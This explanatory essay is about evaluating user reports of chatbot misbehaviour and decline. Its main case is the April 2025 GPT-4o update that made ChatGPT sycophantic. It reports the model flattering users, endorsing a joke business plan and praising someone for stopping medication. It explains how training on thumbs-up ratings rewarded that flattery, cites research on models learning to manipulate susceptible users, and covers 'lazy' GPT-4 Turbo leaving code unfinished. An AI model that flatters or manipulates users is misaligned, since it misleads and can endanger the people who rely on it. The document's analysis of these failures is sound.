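Failing to reproduce a posted conversation seldom shows that it is fake. If a reader at first thinks a post is equally likely to be fake or to show genuine behavior that occurs in 1% of attempts, 30 failed attempts to repeat it should change that view only slightly. All 30 would fail if the post were fake, but there is also a 74% chance that all 30 would fail if it were genuine. The probability that the post is genuine therefore falls only from 50% to about 43%. Failures are much stronger evidence against a post that claims the chatbot does this every time, or even half the time. If the true rate were 50%, the chance of 30 failures in a row would be about one in a billion.

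The calculation assumes that the attempts are alike and don't influence one another. Each should start in a new chat with memory off, and the tester should decide beforehand how many to make and what will count as a success. Someone who keeps trying until the behavior appears and then stops tends to overstate the rate. Forum threads can also overstate it. If 500 readers each try a prompt once and only the one who succeeds replies, the thread shows one confirmation and none of the 499 failures. The calculation also applies only to the conditions tested. If the original poster's memory or custom instructions contributed to the behavior, even 300 failures on a clean account would not rule out a high rate on the poster's account.

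### Automated and promotional posts

Some accounts that post or confirm a complaint may not belong to ordinary users. On September 8, 2025, Sam Altman wrote on X about a Reddit thread full of praise for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The thread was on a forum for users of Anthropic's rival Claude Code, according to heise online's *Sam Altman*. "I assume it's all fake/bots", Altman wrote, as quoted in *Sam Altman says people are starting to talk like AI* (Lake, 2025). He added that he knew Codex really was growing fast, but said discussion of AI on Reddit and Twitter felt "very fake" compared with a year or two before.

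Most of Altman's explanations involved real people, who had picked up the habits of chatbot prose, copied one another's enthusiasms or written for engagement. He mentioned "probably some bots" at the end. People often cite the remark as evidence that bots have taken over these forums, which is much more than he said. He also said that the trend described in the thread was real, even though the thread felt fake to him. He added that other companies had "astroturfed" OpenAI, meaning they had disguised promotion as the spontaneous views of users. He named no company and gave no evidence in the post, and he had an obvious interest in how people talked about his products.

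In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) measured how much text on Reddit comes from language models, though not how much is promotional. They ran a detector called Fast-DetectGPT on posts and comments from 51 popular subreddits between 2022 and 2024. They found that machine-written text was marginal overall but reached up to 9% in some communities in some months, and that a small share of users often produced much of it. They designed the method to avoid false accusations, so it probably missed a lot of machine-written text. It counted only texts that the detector rated at least 99% likely to be machine-written. It also ignored anything under 250 tokens, or roughly 190 words, which excluded three quarters of the comments, including any short bot replies that agreed with a complaint.

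*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) used two detectors to look for machine-written text in 223,775 comments from 149 communities. Machine-written comments did not increase faster in communities where people ask for information than in the comparison group, though they may have risen in both. GPT-4o was the only model whose comments Fast-DetectGPT could reliably recognize, so estimates that depend on this detector may miss text from other models.

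Detectors also mistake human writing for AI text. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) tested an old OpenAI detector, built to recognize GPT-2, on 59,947 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of the others. Some of the flagged posts may have been machine-written, but if most were not, the detector would still flag one or two percent of posts on a forum with no AI text. Even a correctly flagged complaint may be true, because someone with poor English may have asked a chatbot to tidy up an accurate account.

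Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts, some with invented identities, that took part in ordinary discussions on the debating forum r/ChangeMyView. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyzes 1,532 of the accounts' comments and notes that people consistently struggle to recognize AI-written text. *Position* (2026), a paper about attempts to influence the sources that AI systems retrieve, argues that companies can gain more by hiding promotion in apparently neutral forum posts than by paying for labeled advertisements.

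None of these studies measures how many posts on r/ChatGPT or r/ClaudeAI come from bots or paid promoters, so there is little support for assuming that the accounts are all bots or all customers. Who wrote a post matters least when it includes a prompt that other people can run themselves, as in the David Mayer case. It matters much more when forty accounts in a thread agree that Claude has become useless and recommend Codex without showing a conversation, because one person could run many of those accounts and readers have nothing to test.

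## Judging a sudden wave of similar posts: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Over a few days in late April 2025, many ChatGPT users complained that the chatbot had started praising almost anything they wrote. A wave of similar posts can sometimes show that a product has changed, which a single transcript cannot do, provided that most of the posts are independent. OpenAI confirmed that an update had made its model more sycophantic, withdrew the update within days, and later explained how its tests had missed the fault. Outsiders can therefore compare users' claims with the company's disclosures.

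### From release to rollback

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI began rolling out an updated version on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Altman wrote on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI published no official list of changes. The company's short description mentioned memory, scientific subjects and more productive conversations, but not extra praise. That same Friday, Altman conceded on X that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattering, and promised a fix. PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's latest build is such a pathological ass-kisser* (2025) reproduces his reply.

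Complaints multiplied over the weekend. On OpenAI's community forum, a user started a thread called *What Is Wrong With GPT4o?* and listed six posts that had ranked near the top of Reddit in the previous 12 hours. In the titles, one poster wrote that GPT-4o had decided its user was a prophet "in less than 6 messages", and another asked, "Is ChatGPT love bombing me?" Three of the six posts described the model as new or updated. Some titles, such as "Oh God Please Stop This", didn't describe the behavior. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the reply that prompted that last complaint, in which ChatGPT told the user that "you just said something deep as hell without flinching".

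OpenAI later wrote that by Sunday it was clear the model was not meeting its expectations. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", as VentureBeat (2025) reported the next day. On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it first, and paying users got it later on Tuesday. OpenAI published a brief explanation on Tuesday night and a much longer one on May 2.

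### The business idea and the medication posts

In one widely shared Reddit post, a user described pitching ChatGPT a joke product, literal "shit on a stick". The user wrote in the title that ChatGPT had called the idea genius and told them to put $30,000 into it. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, reproduces part of the reply, in which ChatGPT describes the product as "performance art disguised as a gag gift" and praises the user's planning of production, safety and marketing.

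The user also published the prompt, so readers could check whether it asked for flattery and run it themselves. Judging by the reply, the prompt seems to have been a fairly detailed plan, with named products such as "Personalized Piles". The plan was comic, and Willison notes that ChatGPT's system prompt had included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe". Some of the enthusiasm may therefore have been the chatbot playing along, though that is a weaker excuse for its advice to spend $30,000.

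To show a change, someone had to run the prompt on both versions of GPT-4o, or use a test that gives a number to compare. *Asking GPT-4o to judge increasingly terrible business ideas*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, describes such a test. Matt Shumer offered GPT-4o worse and worse ideas until it advised against one, which took about four tries. If one version advises against the second idea and the next version still endorses the tenth, that is some evidence of a change, though each version would need several runs.

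Posts about medication were more alarming. Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, published by the BBC, reports that a Reddit user described ChatGPT endorsing their decision to stop taking medication. CNN (2025) quotes a message that also mentioned a "spiritual awakening journey", to which the chatbot replied, "I am so proud of you." OpenAI declined the BBC's request for comment on the case. Neither report establishes whether the user had stopped taking medication or was trying out the new model.

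A similar message, posted on X by @AISafetyMemes, an account that often criticizes AI companies, was a test. The prompt came from an imaginary person who had stopped taking medication and left their family over "radio signals" coming through the walls. ChatGPT answered "good for you" and praised the person for speaking their truth. VentureBeat presented the message as an example prompt, and its second article, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), said that the user was pretending to have paranoid delusions. But in July, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) listed the exchange as a "reported case" without mentioning the pretense, so readers could easily think the message came from a real patient.

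The staged message is still useful evidence, because nothing in its wording marked it as a test and a person in a real crisis could have typed the same thing. It shows that ChatGPT could encourage someone who appeared to be delusional, but not that it had encouraged anyone who was ill.

### What made the wave convincing

Four features made these posts much stronger evidence together than any of them was alone. Each feature counts against a different innocent explanation.

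| Feature | Explanation it makes less likely | What users posted in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Many separate users | One person's memory, custom instructions or forgery produced the reply | Complaints on Reddit, X and OpenAI's forum |
| One recent date | The behavior is old and people have only just noticed it | A surge within days of the release |
| One specific behavior | Users are venting unrelated disappointments | Praise or agreement that the user's message did not deserve |
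| Prompts that others can try | Posters invented or exaggerated the replies | The business plan and several short test messages |

The third feature is easy to undervalue. A hundred people can agree that "ChatGPT has got worse" without having seen the same fault, because the complaint can cover a slow reply, a wrong date or a refusal to write a poem. In April, users sent the chatbot very different messages and got the same kind of answer. One claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster from a runaway trolley, and ChatGPT said the user had "prioritized what mattered most to you in the moment". Josh Whiton, a self-described AI philosopher, asked about his IQ in deliberately misspelled and ungrammatical English, and the chatbot estimated 130 to 145, above at least 98% of people. Because the subjects were so different, the posts could not all have been copies of one screenshot.

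Some users had complained about ChatGPT's flattery before the April 25 update. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025) includes an X post from April 18 saying that ChatGPT was "suddenly the biggest suckup I've ever met". eWeek's *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* linked similar complaints, including Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes, to an update on March 27. Altman blamed the last couple of updates. Users were right that the April version was more sycophantic, as OpenAI confirmed, but wrong if they assumed the flattery had begun with it.

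Copying also made the wave look larger than it was. For example, 200 posts about the same eight conversations would provide only eight observations. Clement Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face, reposted on X a screenshot of a Reddit post about a friend whom ChatGPT was encouraging to end a relationship. The Reddit user was telling the story second-hand, so a reader who saw it on both sites had seen two posts but no transcript. The business plan appeared in many articles, all describing one conversation.

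Joking also skewed which replies people posted. Once people had seen a funny reply, they had a reason to write stranger prompts and post the best result. An absurd prompt is a fair test of whether a chatbot will ever disagree, but people who got a sensible answer had nothing amusing to post. The thread on OpenAI's forum contains one dissenting reply, from a user who found GPT-4o "still the same" after the update, only chattier. Another participant kept posting explanations that ChatGPT had written about its own "latest upgrades", until others asked them to stop. Those explanations were not evidence about the update, although one included the valid point that the prophet screenshot lacked the earlier conversation.

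Less obvious evidence came from Connor Leahy, an AI researcher quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*. Leahy said that when the update arrived, strangers began sending him at least ten times as many "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" a day as usual. He called this purely anecdotal, and he may have been paying more attention that week. But the people writing to him were not complaining about flattery, so they could not have been copying other people's complaints.

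### How thumbs-up ratings could reward agreement

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the company scores them using several reward signals, then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

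A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could go wrong. A user submits a poor business plan, and the model drafts one frank answer and one flattering answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original reward signals score the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. Users who rate such answers give a thumbs-up to 50% of the frank ones and 90% of the flattering ones. If the ratings have a weight of $w$ in the total reward, and the original signals have the remaining $1-w$, the totals are

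$$R_{\text{frank}} = 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w = 0.8 - 0.3w,$$

$$R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.6(1-w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w.$$

The frank answer scores higher overall while $w$ is below one third. Above that, training pushes the model toward flattery, even though the original signals are unchanged and still score the frank answer higher. OpenAI gave a similar explanation. It believed that its changes had together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

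This can happen even if users don't prefer bad advice, because they usually rate an answer soon after reading it, before they have acted on it. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to "your plan is brilliant" and loses money six months later is unlikely to go back and change the rating. The person rating the answer is also the one being complimented, and a thumbs-up doesn't record whether it was for accuracy or kindness. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

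Researchers had found a related danger before the update. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) studied models trained to win users' approval. As *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) summarizes the result, such a model learns to target the most susceptible users when their traits are visible to it. When those traits are hidden, in theory, training will favor whatever earns the most approval on average across all users. ChatGPT's memory can make some traits visible. OpenAI said memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

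The ratings were probably not the only cause. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said that better memory and fresher data, which had each looked beneficial alone, may also have contributed in combination. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, had written on April 28 that the update launched with a system message that "had unintended behavior effects". In its May explanation, OpenAI mentioned the system prompt only as part of the fix, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the new weights and how much from the prompt.

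Accounts also differ on how new the use of ratings was. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, understood the May explanation to mean that OpenAI had used thumbs data as an additional reward for the first time. But in its April explanation, OpenAI described ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used ratings in another way.

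### Why OpenAI's tests missed it

OpenAI ran several kinds of tests, and most favored the update. Its offline evaluations, which use prepared prompts rather than real use, covered mathematics, programming, personality and general usefulness, and the results "generally looked good". The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers about topics like suicide and health. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, included an instruction not to be sycophantic, but no launch test checked for sycophancy.

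OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small random share of users gets the new version and the company compares their behavior with everyone else's. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful for testing on users. One, which staff came to call HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day.

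The A/B tests could not have been a good check on the new reward, because they included thumbs ratings among their measures. If flattery attracts thumbs-up, a model trained to earn them will flatter more and then do well on a test that counts them. Choosing the best performer from several candidates adds to the problem, since the most flattering candidate has an advantage. Measuring daily returns doesn't solve it either, because a person may come back for good advice or for pleasant praise.

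OpenAI asks experienced staff to talk with each new model before launch, in what it calls "vibe checks". According to its May account, some testers said the model felt "slightly off", but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the positive numbers, and it released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

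Later reporting suggests a more specific warning. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had created an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement unless the company didn't count the channel as formal testing. OpenAI did say that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Either way, some people at the company had doubts about the model before its public release.

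Sycophancy tests were possible at the time, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022 and OpenAI was already working on its own. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, agrees in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company should have had such tests, but asks what they would have shown. A bad score would have backed the testers' unease with a number, but OpenAI would still have had to weigh it against favorable A/B results.

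### Ratings, complaints and the decision to withdraw

User feedback helped cause ChatGPT's excessive praise and also helped expose it. The ratings came from users who judged one answer at a time, usually without seeing what ChatGPT told anyone else, and a compliment is more convincing when it seems personal. On Reddit, users could compare their compliments and see that ChatGPT was also calling many other people brilliant. They could also explain why the praise was wrong, which they couldn't do with a thumbs-down.

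Written complaints gave a one-sided picture of users' opinions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated the update, but the A/B results suggest that many others were content. Users who discussed sycophancy online were also divided. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 9.5% of the discussions expressed serious concern about it and about 10% were positive. The complaints showed that the flattery was real and sometimes dangerous, but not that most users disliked it. Praising someone for stopping their medication would have been unsafe even if a large majority of users had liked the update.

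The forums' contribution to the withdrawal is harder to measure. OpenAI says it spent the two days after the rollout watching "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", but it has not published those signals or separated public posts from ratings. The weekend's Reddit posts came after Altman had admitted on Friday that the model flattered too much, so they were not an early warning. The X complaint of April 18 preceded his admission by a week, but staff had known of the problem before that complaint.

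The public outcry nevertheless probably hastened the rollback. OpenAI had released the model over its testers' objections because its metrics were good, but was rolling it back three days later, after users had complained and shared conversations that were hard to defend. In its first explanation, OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this". Many of the examples came from Reddit. Well-known figures such as Delangue and Emmett Shear, who had briefly run OpenAI in 2023, drew attention to them on X, where Altman also responded.

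Users were less successful at explaining the cause. One participant in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, thought the company had trained the model to flatter people so that they would stay longer. Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, told Reddit users after the rollback that the sycophancy was unintentional. The later reporting partly supports the participant's suspicion, because OpenAI had counted higher daily return rates in HH's favor, but it does not show that anyone intended to make the model flatter users.

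### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to consider blocking a release over behavior or personality problems, even when A/B results were good. It also planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers could try some models early, and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. For users trying to interpret a wave of complaints, the most useful promise was to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

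Mowshowitz welcomed the disclosures but pointed out that OpenAI had not promised to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. He would have given the expert testers something close to a veto. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification of them.

The rollback did not remove the problem. It restored the version from late March, known internally as GG, which was one of the updates Altman had called too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. After the rollback, a CNN reporter asked ChatGPT whether she was a god and got a polite no, but that was only one answer. Two weeks later, Futurism's *Sycophancy R Us* found little evidence of a real fix. Users who still reported flattery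 in May could have been describing the model's actual behavior, rather than imagining it or repeating old complaints. In August OpenAI made the less flattering GPT-5 the default, and some users complained that it was cold.

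## Telling a changed model from changed expectations

The complaints about GPT-4o in April 2025 described a particular behavior, and OpenAI confirmed that an update had made it worse. Many complaints are vaguer. A user writes that a chatbot "got dumber" this month, and the developer replies that nothing has changed. This is harder to judge than a report of a specific answer because the user usually has no record of the earlier answers. They are comparing the new answer with ones they remember, which were probably the best ones and answered different questions. The user's expectations may also have changed, if they have since learned what the product gets wrong or tried a better one.

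### Six explanations for a decline

At least six things can make a chatbot seem worse, and several can happen at once.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The product changed | Complaints start near one date and concern one product, and old prompts now get different answers |
| Chance | Good and bad answers are mixed, and a prompt that failed soon works again |
| Harder tasks | Old prompts still work, and the failures are on newer, more ambitious ones |
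| Longer conversations | The same request works in a new chat |
| Fading novelty or rising standards | Dissatisfaction grows slowly and extends to rival products |
| Attention drawn by other posts | Complaints follow a popular post, and users find the same fault in their old chats |

Some complaints of decline are correct, as Anthropic's accounts of faults in Claude in 2025 and 2026 show. But chance alone can produce many sincere reports of decline. Suppose a chatbot succeeds at 70% of tasks of a certain kind, and a million people each give it three such tasks in a day. If the failures are independent, all three tasks will fail for $0.3^3$, or 2.7%, of those people. Any of these 27,000 users who had a good week beforehand could reasonably think the model had become worse overnight.

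People also ask for more as they learn what a chatbot can do. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compares models trained on prompts from an earlier period with models trained on prompts from the test period. The earlier model gave the worse answer more often as more months passed. An unchanged model can therefore become less suited to what its users ask.

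An unchanged model can give worse answers as a conversation gets longer. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that accuracy fell within the first 20 turns when the model kept the earlier dialogue, even though the tasks got no harder. Its replies remained coherent, so a user might not notice the errors until much later. Someone who does a month's work in a single chat may correctly report that the answers got worse but wrongly conclude that the developer changed the model.

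These explanations can also combine. After users complained in 2025 that OpenAI's programming agent had gotten worse, Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the Codex team had found no single large fault. The team blamed several smaller problems together with "shifts in behavior over time". Some of those shifts had been encouraged by new features such as compaction, which condenses a long session so that it can continue.

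### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by early summer users on r/OpenAI, r/ChatGPT and Twitter were complaining that it had declined. VentureBeat quoted a subscriber who said it had gone from "a great assistant sous-chef to dishwasher". In June Logan Kilpatrick of OpenAI said the models in the company's API were static and did not change without notice. Willison (2023) pointed out that this did not cover ChatGPT, which he suspected got updates much more often. On July 13, according to The Hindu, Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of product, denied that the company had made GPT-4 dumber and said each new version was smarter than the last. He hypothesized that people who use a model more heavily start to notice problems they had missed.

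Within days, some users thought a study had proved him wrong. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, and of the older GPT-3.5, by sending them identical questions. The API offered both versions of each model under dated names, so the researchers knew which one they were testing. They used the default system prompt and set the randomness of the answers low. The table gives GPT-4's results from the revised paper.

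| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Saying whether a number is prime | 84.0% correct | 51.1% correct |
| Counting "happy numbers", a puzzle about sums of squared digits | 83.6% correct | 35.2% correct |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% correct | 82.4% correct |
| Multi-step questions, using a search program | 1.2% correct | 37.8% correct |
| Opinion survey questions | 97.6% answered | 22.1% answered |
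| Programming problems, code run exactly as delivered | 52% passed | 10% passed |
| The same code with any surrounding text removed | 52% passed | 70% passed |

GPT-3.5 often moved in the opposite direction, and its score on prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Random variation was much too small to explain the change in its answers to the opinion survey. Between March and June, 27% of those answers changed. When the researchers ran the same version twice, only 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

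The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to how people were reading these results. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they distinguished a model's capability (what it can do) from its behavior (what it does in response to a particular prompt). Developers regularly retrain models to change their behavior, which can hide a capability without removing it. In the clearest example, the programming test, the June version had started to put a line of punctuation before and after its code, which chat programs use to display code neatly. The researchers had asked for code only and submitted each answer unedited, so the extra marks made it fail. Once they removed the marks, the June version did better than the March one. People using ChatGPT in a browser would probably have seen tidier code.

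Narayanan and Kapoor had a more serious objection to the prime-number test. In the first version of the paper, all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version called nearly all of them prime, while the June version called nearly every number composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the preferred guess had changed.

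The revised paper added 500 composite numbers, and the March version was still more accurate, at 84% to the June version's 51%. This result probably differs from Narayanan and Kapoor's because the two groups tested different numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew from all composite numbers in their range, at least half of which are even or end in 5. The March version could recognize these easy cases, whereas the June version answered "composite" 98.7% of the time. The March version was therefore better on this test, though by less than the first paper implied. Much of its advantage came from writing out its steps when told to. The June version had stopped doing this, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four.

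Whether this counts as getting worse depends on what the user needs. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a change in behavior can hurt people as much as a lost capability, because a carefully tuned prompt or program may stop working. In another test, GPT-4 had to answer yes or no in a specified format. It complied 99.5% of the time in March but 0.5% in June, largely because it had begun to capitalize the answer. A program that expects "[yes]" could fail because of the capital letter, even though a person would barely notice it.

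The study showed that two versions of GPT-4, released three months apart, behaved very differently, but not that GPT-4 had declined overall. Zou told Scientific American that it was "very difficult to say, in general," whether it had. The study also did not test the ChatGPT app, which many of the complaints were about. Welinder's hypothesis could still have been right about many users. Willison also thought it more likely that people were seeing more flaws as the novelty wore off, but he criticized OpenAI for not publishing release notes, which would have helped users check.

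### "Lazy" GPT-4 and the December hypothesis

In November 2023 users began to complain that ChatGPT, by then running a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had become lazy. They said it left programs unfinished, with comments telling the user to add the missing parts, or explained how to do a task instead of doing it. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote that month that his own "anecdotal testing" suggested the complaints might be true, according to CIO Dive.

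On December 8, OpenAI (2023) replied on X, "we haven't updated the model since Nov 11th, and this certainly isn't intentional". One user asked how a model's behavior could change if nobody had changed anything. In a post reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable, OpenAI explained that it did not mean the model had changed itself. It said that only some prompts might be getting worse answers, and that customers and employees could take a long time to notice the pattern.

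The complaints and OpenAI's denial could both be true, because a model that had been worse at certain tasks since early November would produce more and more complaints into December without any further update. OpenAI also said that separate training runs on the same data can produce models with noticeably different styles and refusal behavior. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* reports that OpenAI compared new models with old ones using offline evaluations and A/B tests, but a model can do better on average in such tests and still do worse on some prompts.

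One user replying to OpenAI's post asked whether people's expectations were rising. Another wondered whether language models "get seasonal depression". The idea was that a model might do less work in December if its system prompt included the date and it had learned from people who do less work that month.

Rob Lynch, who ran product development at the legal data company UniCourt, tested the December idea through the API. He gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task 477 times with May as the month in the system prompt and 477 times with December. In the results Willison reproduces, the average length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, about 5% less. A t-test, which compares two averages, put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at less than one in four million.

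Other people had trouble repeating the result. Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that the lengths did not follow the bell-shaped distribution that a t-test assumes. He used a test better suited to such data and found no significant difference, according to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*. His objection is fairly weak, because a t-test usually works well with samples as large as these, which were of 477. The failed repetitions are a better reason for doubt. Zaharia told CIO Dive that December text in the training data might be less detailed, but that the effect was small and "could well just be due to chance".

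Even if Lynch's result was sound, it could not explain the complaints. He tested one prompt, and a 5% shorter answer is very different from a program with half its functions missing. The complaints also began too early. Mollick had noticed the problem in November, and Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* mentions users who saw ChatGPT refuse tasks after Thanksgiving, which fell on November 23.

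The symptom itself was easier to confirm. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes a benchmark of 89 programming tasks that the developer of Aider, a coding tool, chose because they tended to provoke unfinished code. GPT-4 Turbo passed 20% of them and left placeholder comments in 12. The GPT-4 version from June passed 26%, even though 28% of the tasks were too large for it to process. The gap may reflect a real difference between the models, but it is only about five tasks. A change to Aider made far more difference. When the tool asked for edits in another format, GPT-4 Turbo passed 61% of the tasks and left placeholder comments in only four.

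Scores on Aider's benchmark fell when the prompt combined several appeals of the kind users had recommended to one another as a remedy, such as telling ChatGPT that they had no hands or would tip it generously. One of the replies to OpenAI said that claiming to have no fingers "fixes it", but a user who tries the trick once and gets a complete program may just have been lucky.

On January 25, 2024, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) describes it as more thorough at tasks such as writing code and "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". In early February, Altman said that GPT-4 should now be much less lazy (Nagpaul, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*, 2024). OpenAI never gave a cause. Users had correctly identified a fault that OpenAI considered real enough to fix, but nobody had good evidence for the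 theory that the model did less work because it was December. An improvement in late January could not test that theory, since the model would have recovered by then anyway if the theory were true.

### Whether users' standards rise

Posts on r/ChatGPT suggest that users came to expect more of ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues found that, among 5,568 requests for help, the share about ChatGPT not working as expected rose from 17% in January 2023 to 32% in November 2025. Questions about how to use it and requests for guidance fell from 61% to 26%. The researchers interpret this shift to mean that users began with open-ended questions and later had firm expectations that the product could fail to meet.

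The figures are equally consistent with the product getting worse. By 2025 ChatGPT had many more features that could break, and OpenAI had replaced the underlying model several times. A complaint that it is "not working as expected" could reflect a change in the product or in what users expect.

The share of complaints could have risen without an increase in their number. Of every 100 help requests in January 2023, 61 asked for guidance or how to use ChatGPT, 17 said it was not working as expected, and 22 were about something else. If the 61 had dropped to 14 and nothing else had changed, the 17 complaints would make up 32% of the remaining 53 requests, the same share as in November 2025. People may have stopped asking how to use a familiar product. The automatic sorting adds some uncertainty, because it could not categorize 22% of the requests in the first month or 37% in the last.

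Better evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models with fixed versions. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that voters often compared in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

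In 2024, the stronger model in each pair won a steady share of the votes for a single winner. That share should have fallen if the models had secretly deteriorated at different rates or if voters had become careless. The arrival of harsher people on the site explains at most part of the trend, because votes that appeared to come from the same person also became harsher over time. Newcomers were also harsher in their first vote than earlier newcomers. Controlling for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts and the length of the conversation reduced the trend only slightly, to 1.57 points a month.

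Voters did not know which models they were judging, so complaints about a particular model could not have biased them against it. Yet anyone tracking each model's rejections separately would have concluded that 17 of the 18 most frequently judged models had got worse. The models on the site improved a great deal over the same period, while the overall share of "both are bad" votes rose only from 19.4% to 20.6%. Chen, Zheng and Zhu infer that people's standards rose as the technology improved.

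A rise of one or two points a month might explain why an old model gradually seems disappointing, but it cannot explain why thousands of people notice the same new fault on the same day. The study also provides little evidence about the GPT-4 dispute, because 92% of the votes came from 2024. The records contain no prompts or answers, so the controls may have missed a shift toward harder questions. The votes also can't show whether people demanded more or had become better at spotting mistakes, and nobody asked the voters whether they thought a model had declined.

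No published controlled experiment appears to have tested whether people perceive decline in a model that has not changed. The closest studies measured how much people liked a chatbot over repeated conversations, but someone can tire of a chatbot without believing that its answers have become worse. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) summarizes a study by Croes and Antheunis in which participants had seven five-minute chats over three weeks and felt less socially attracted to the chatbot as time went on. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long study in which people at first found emotional conversations with an AI more engaging and likeable than political ones, but that advantage wore off.

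Chen, Zheng and Zhu propose testing directly for changed expectations by having people use either stronger or weaker AI and then rate the same saved answers. A user who has kept old answers can run a similar test by rerunning the prompts and asking a friend to choose between the old and new answers without knowing which is which. On Chatbot Arena, users' choices between two answers stayed stable in 2024, but their judgments of whether either answer was good enough changed.

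## Finding the cause of a reported decline

When many users report a decline at once, they usually also post theories about its cause. Outsiders can test these theories against dates, because a change can't have caused complaints that began before it. They can also check whether the complaints involve products the change reached. Usually only the developer can say what changed, but outsiders can test its account in the same way.

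### Claude in August and September 2025

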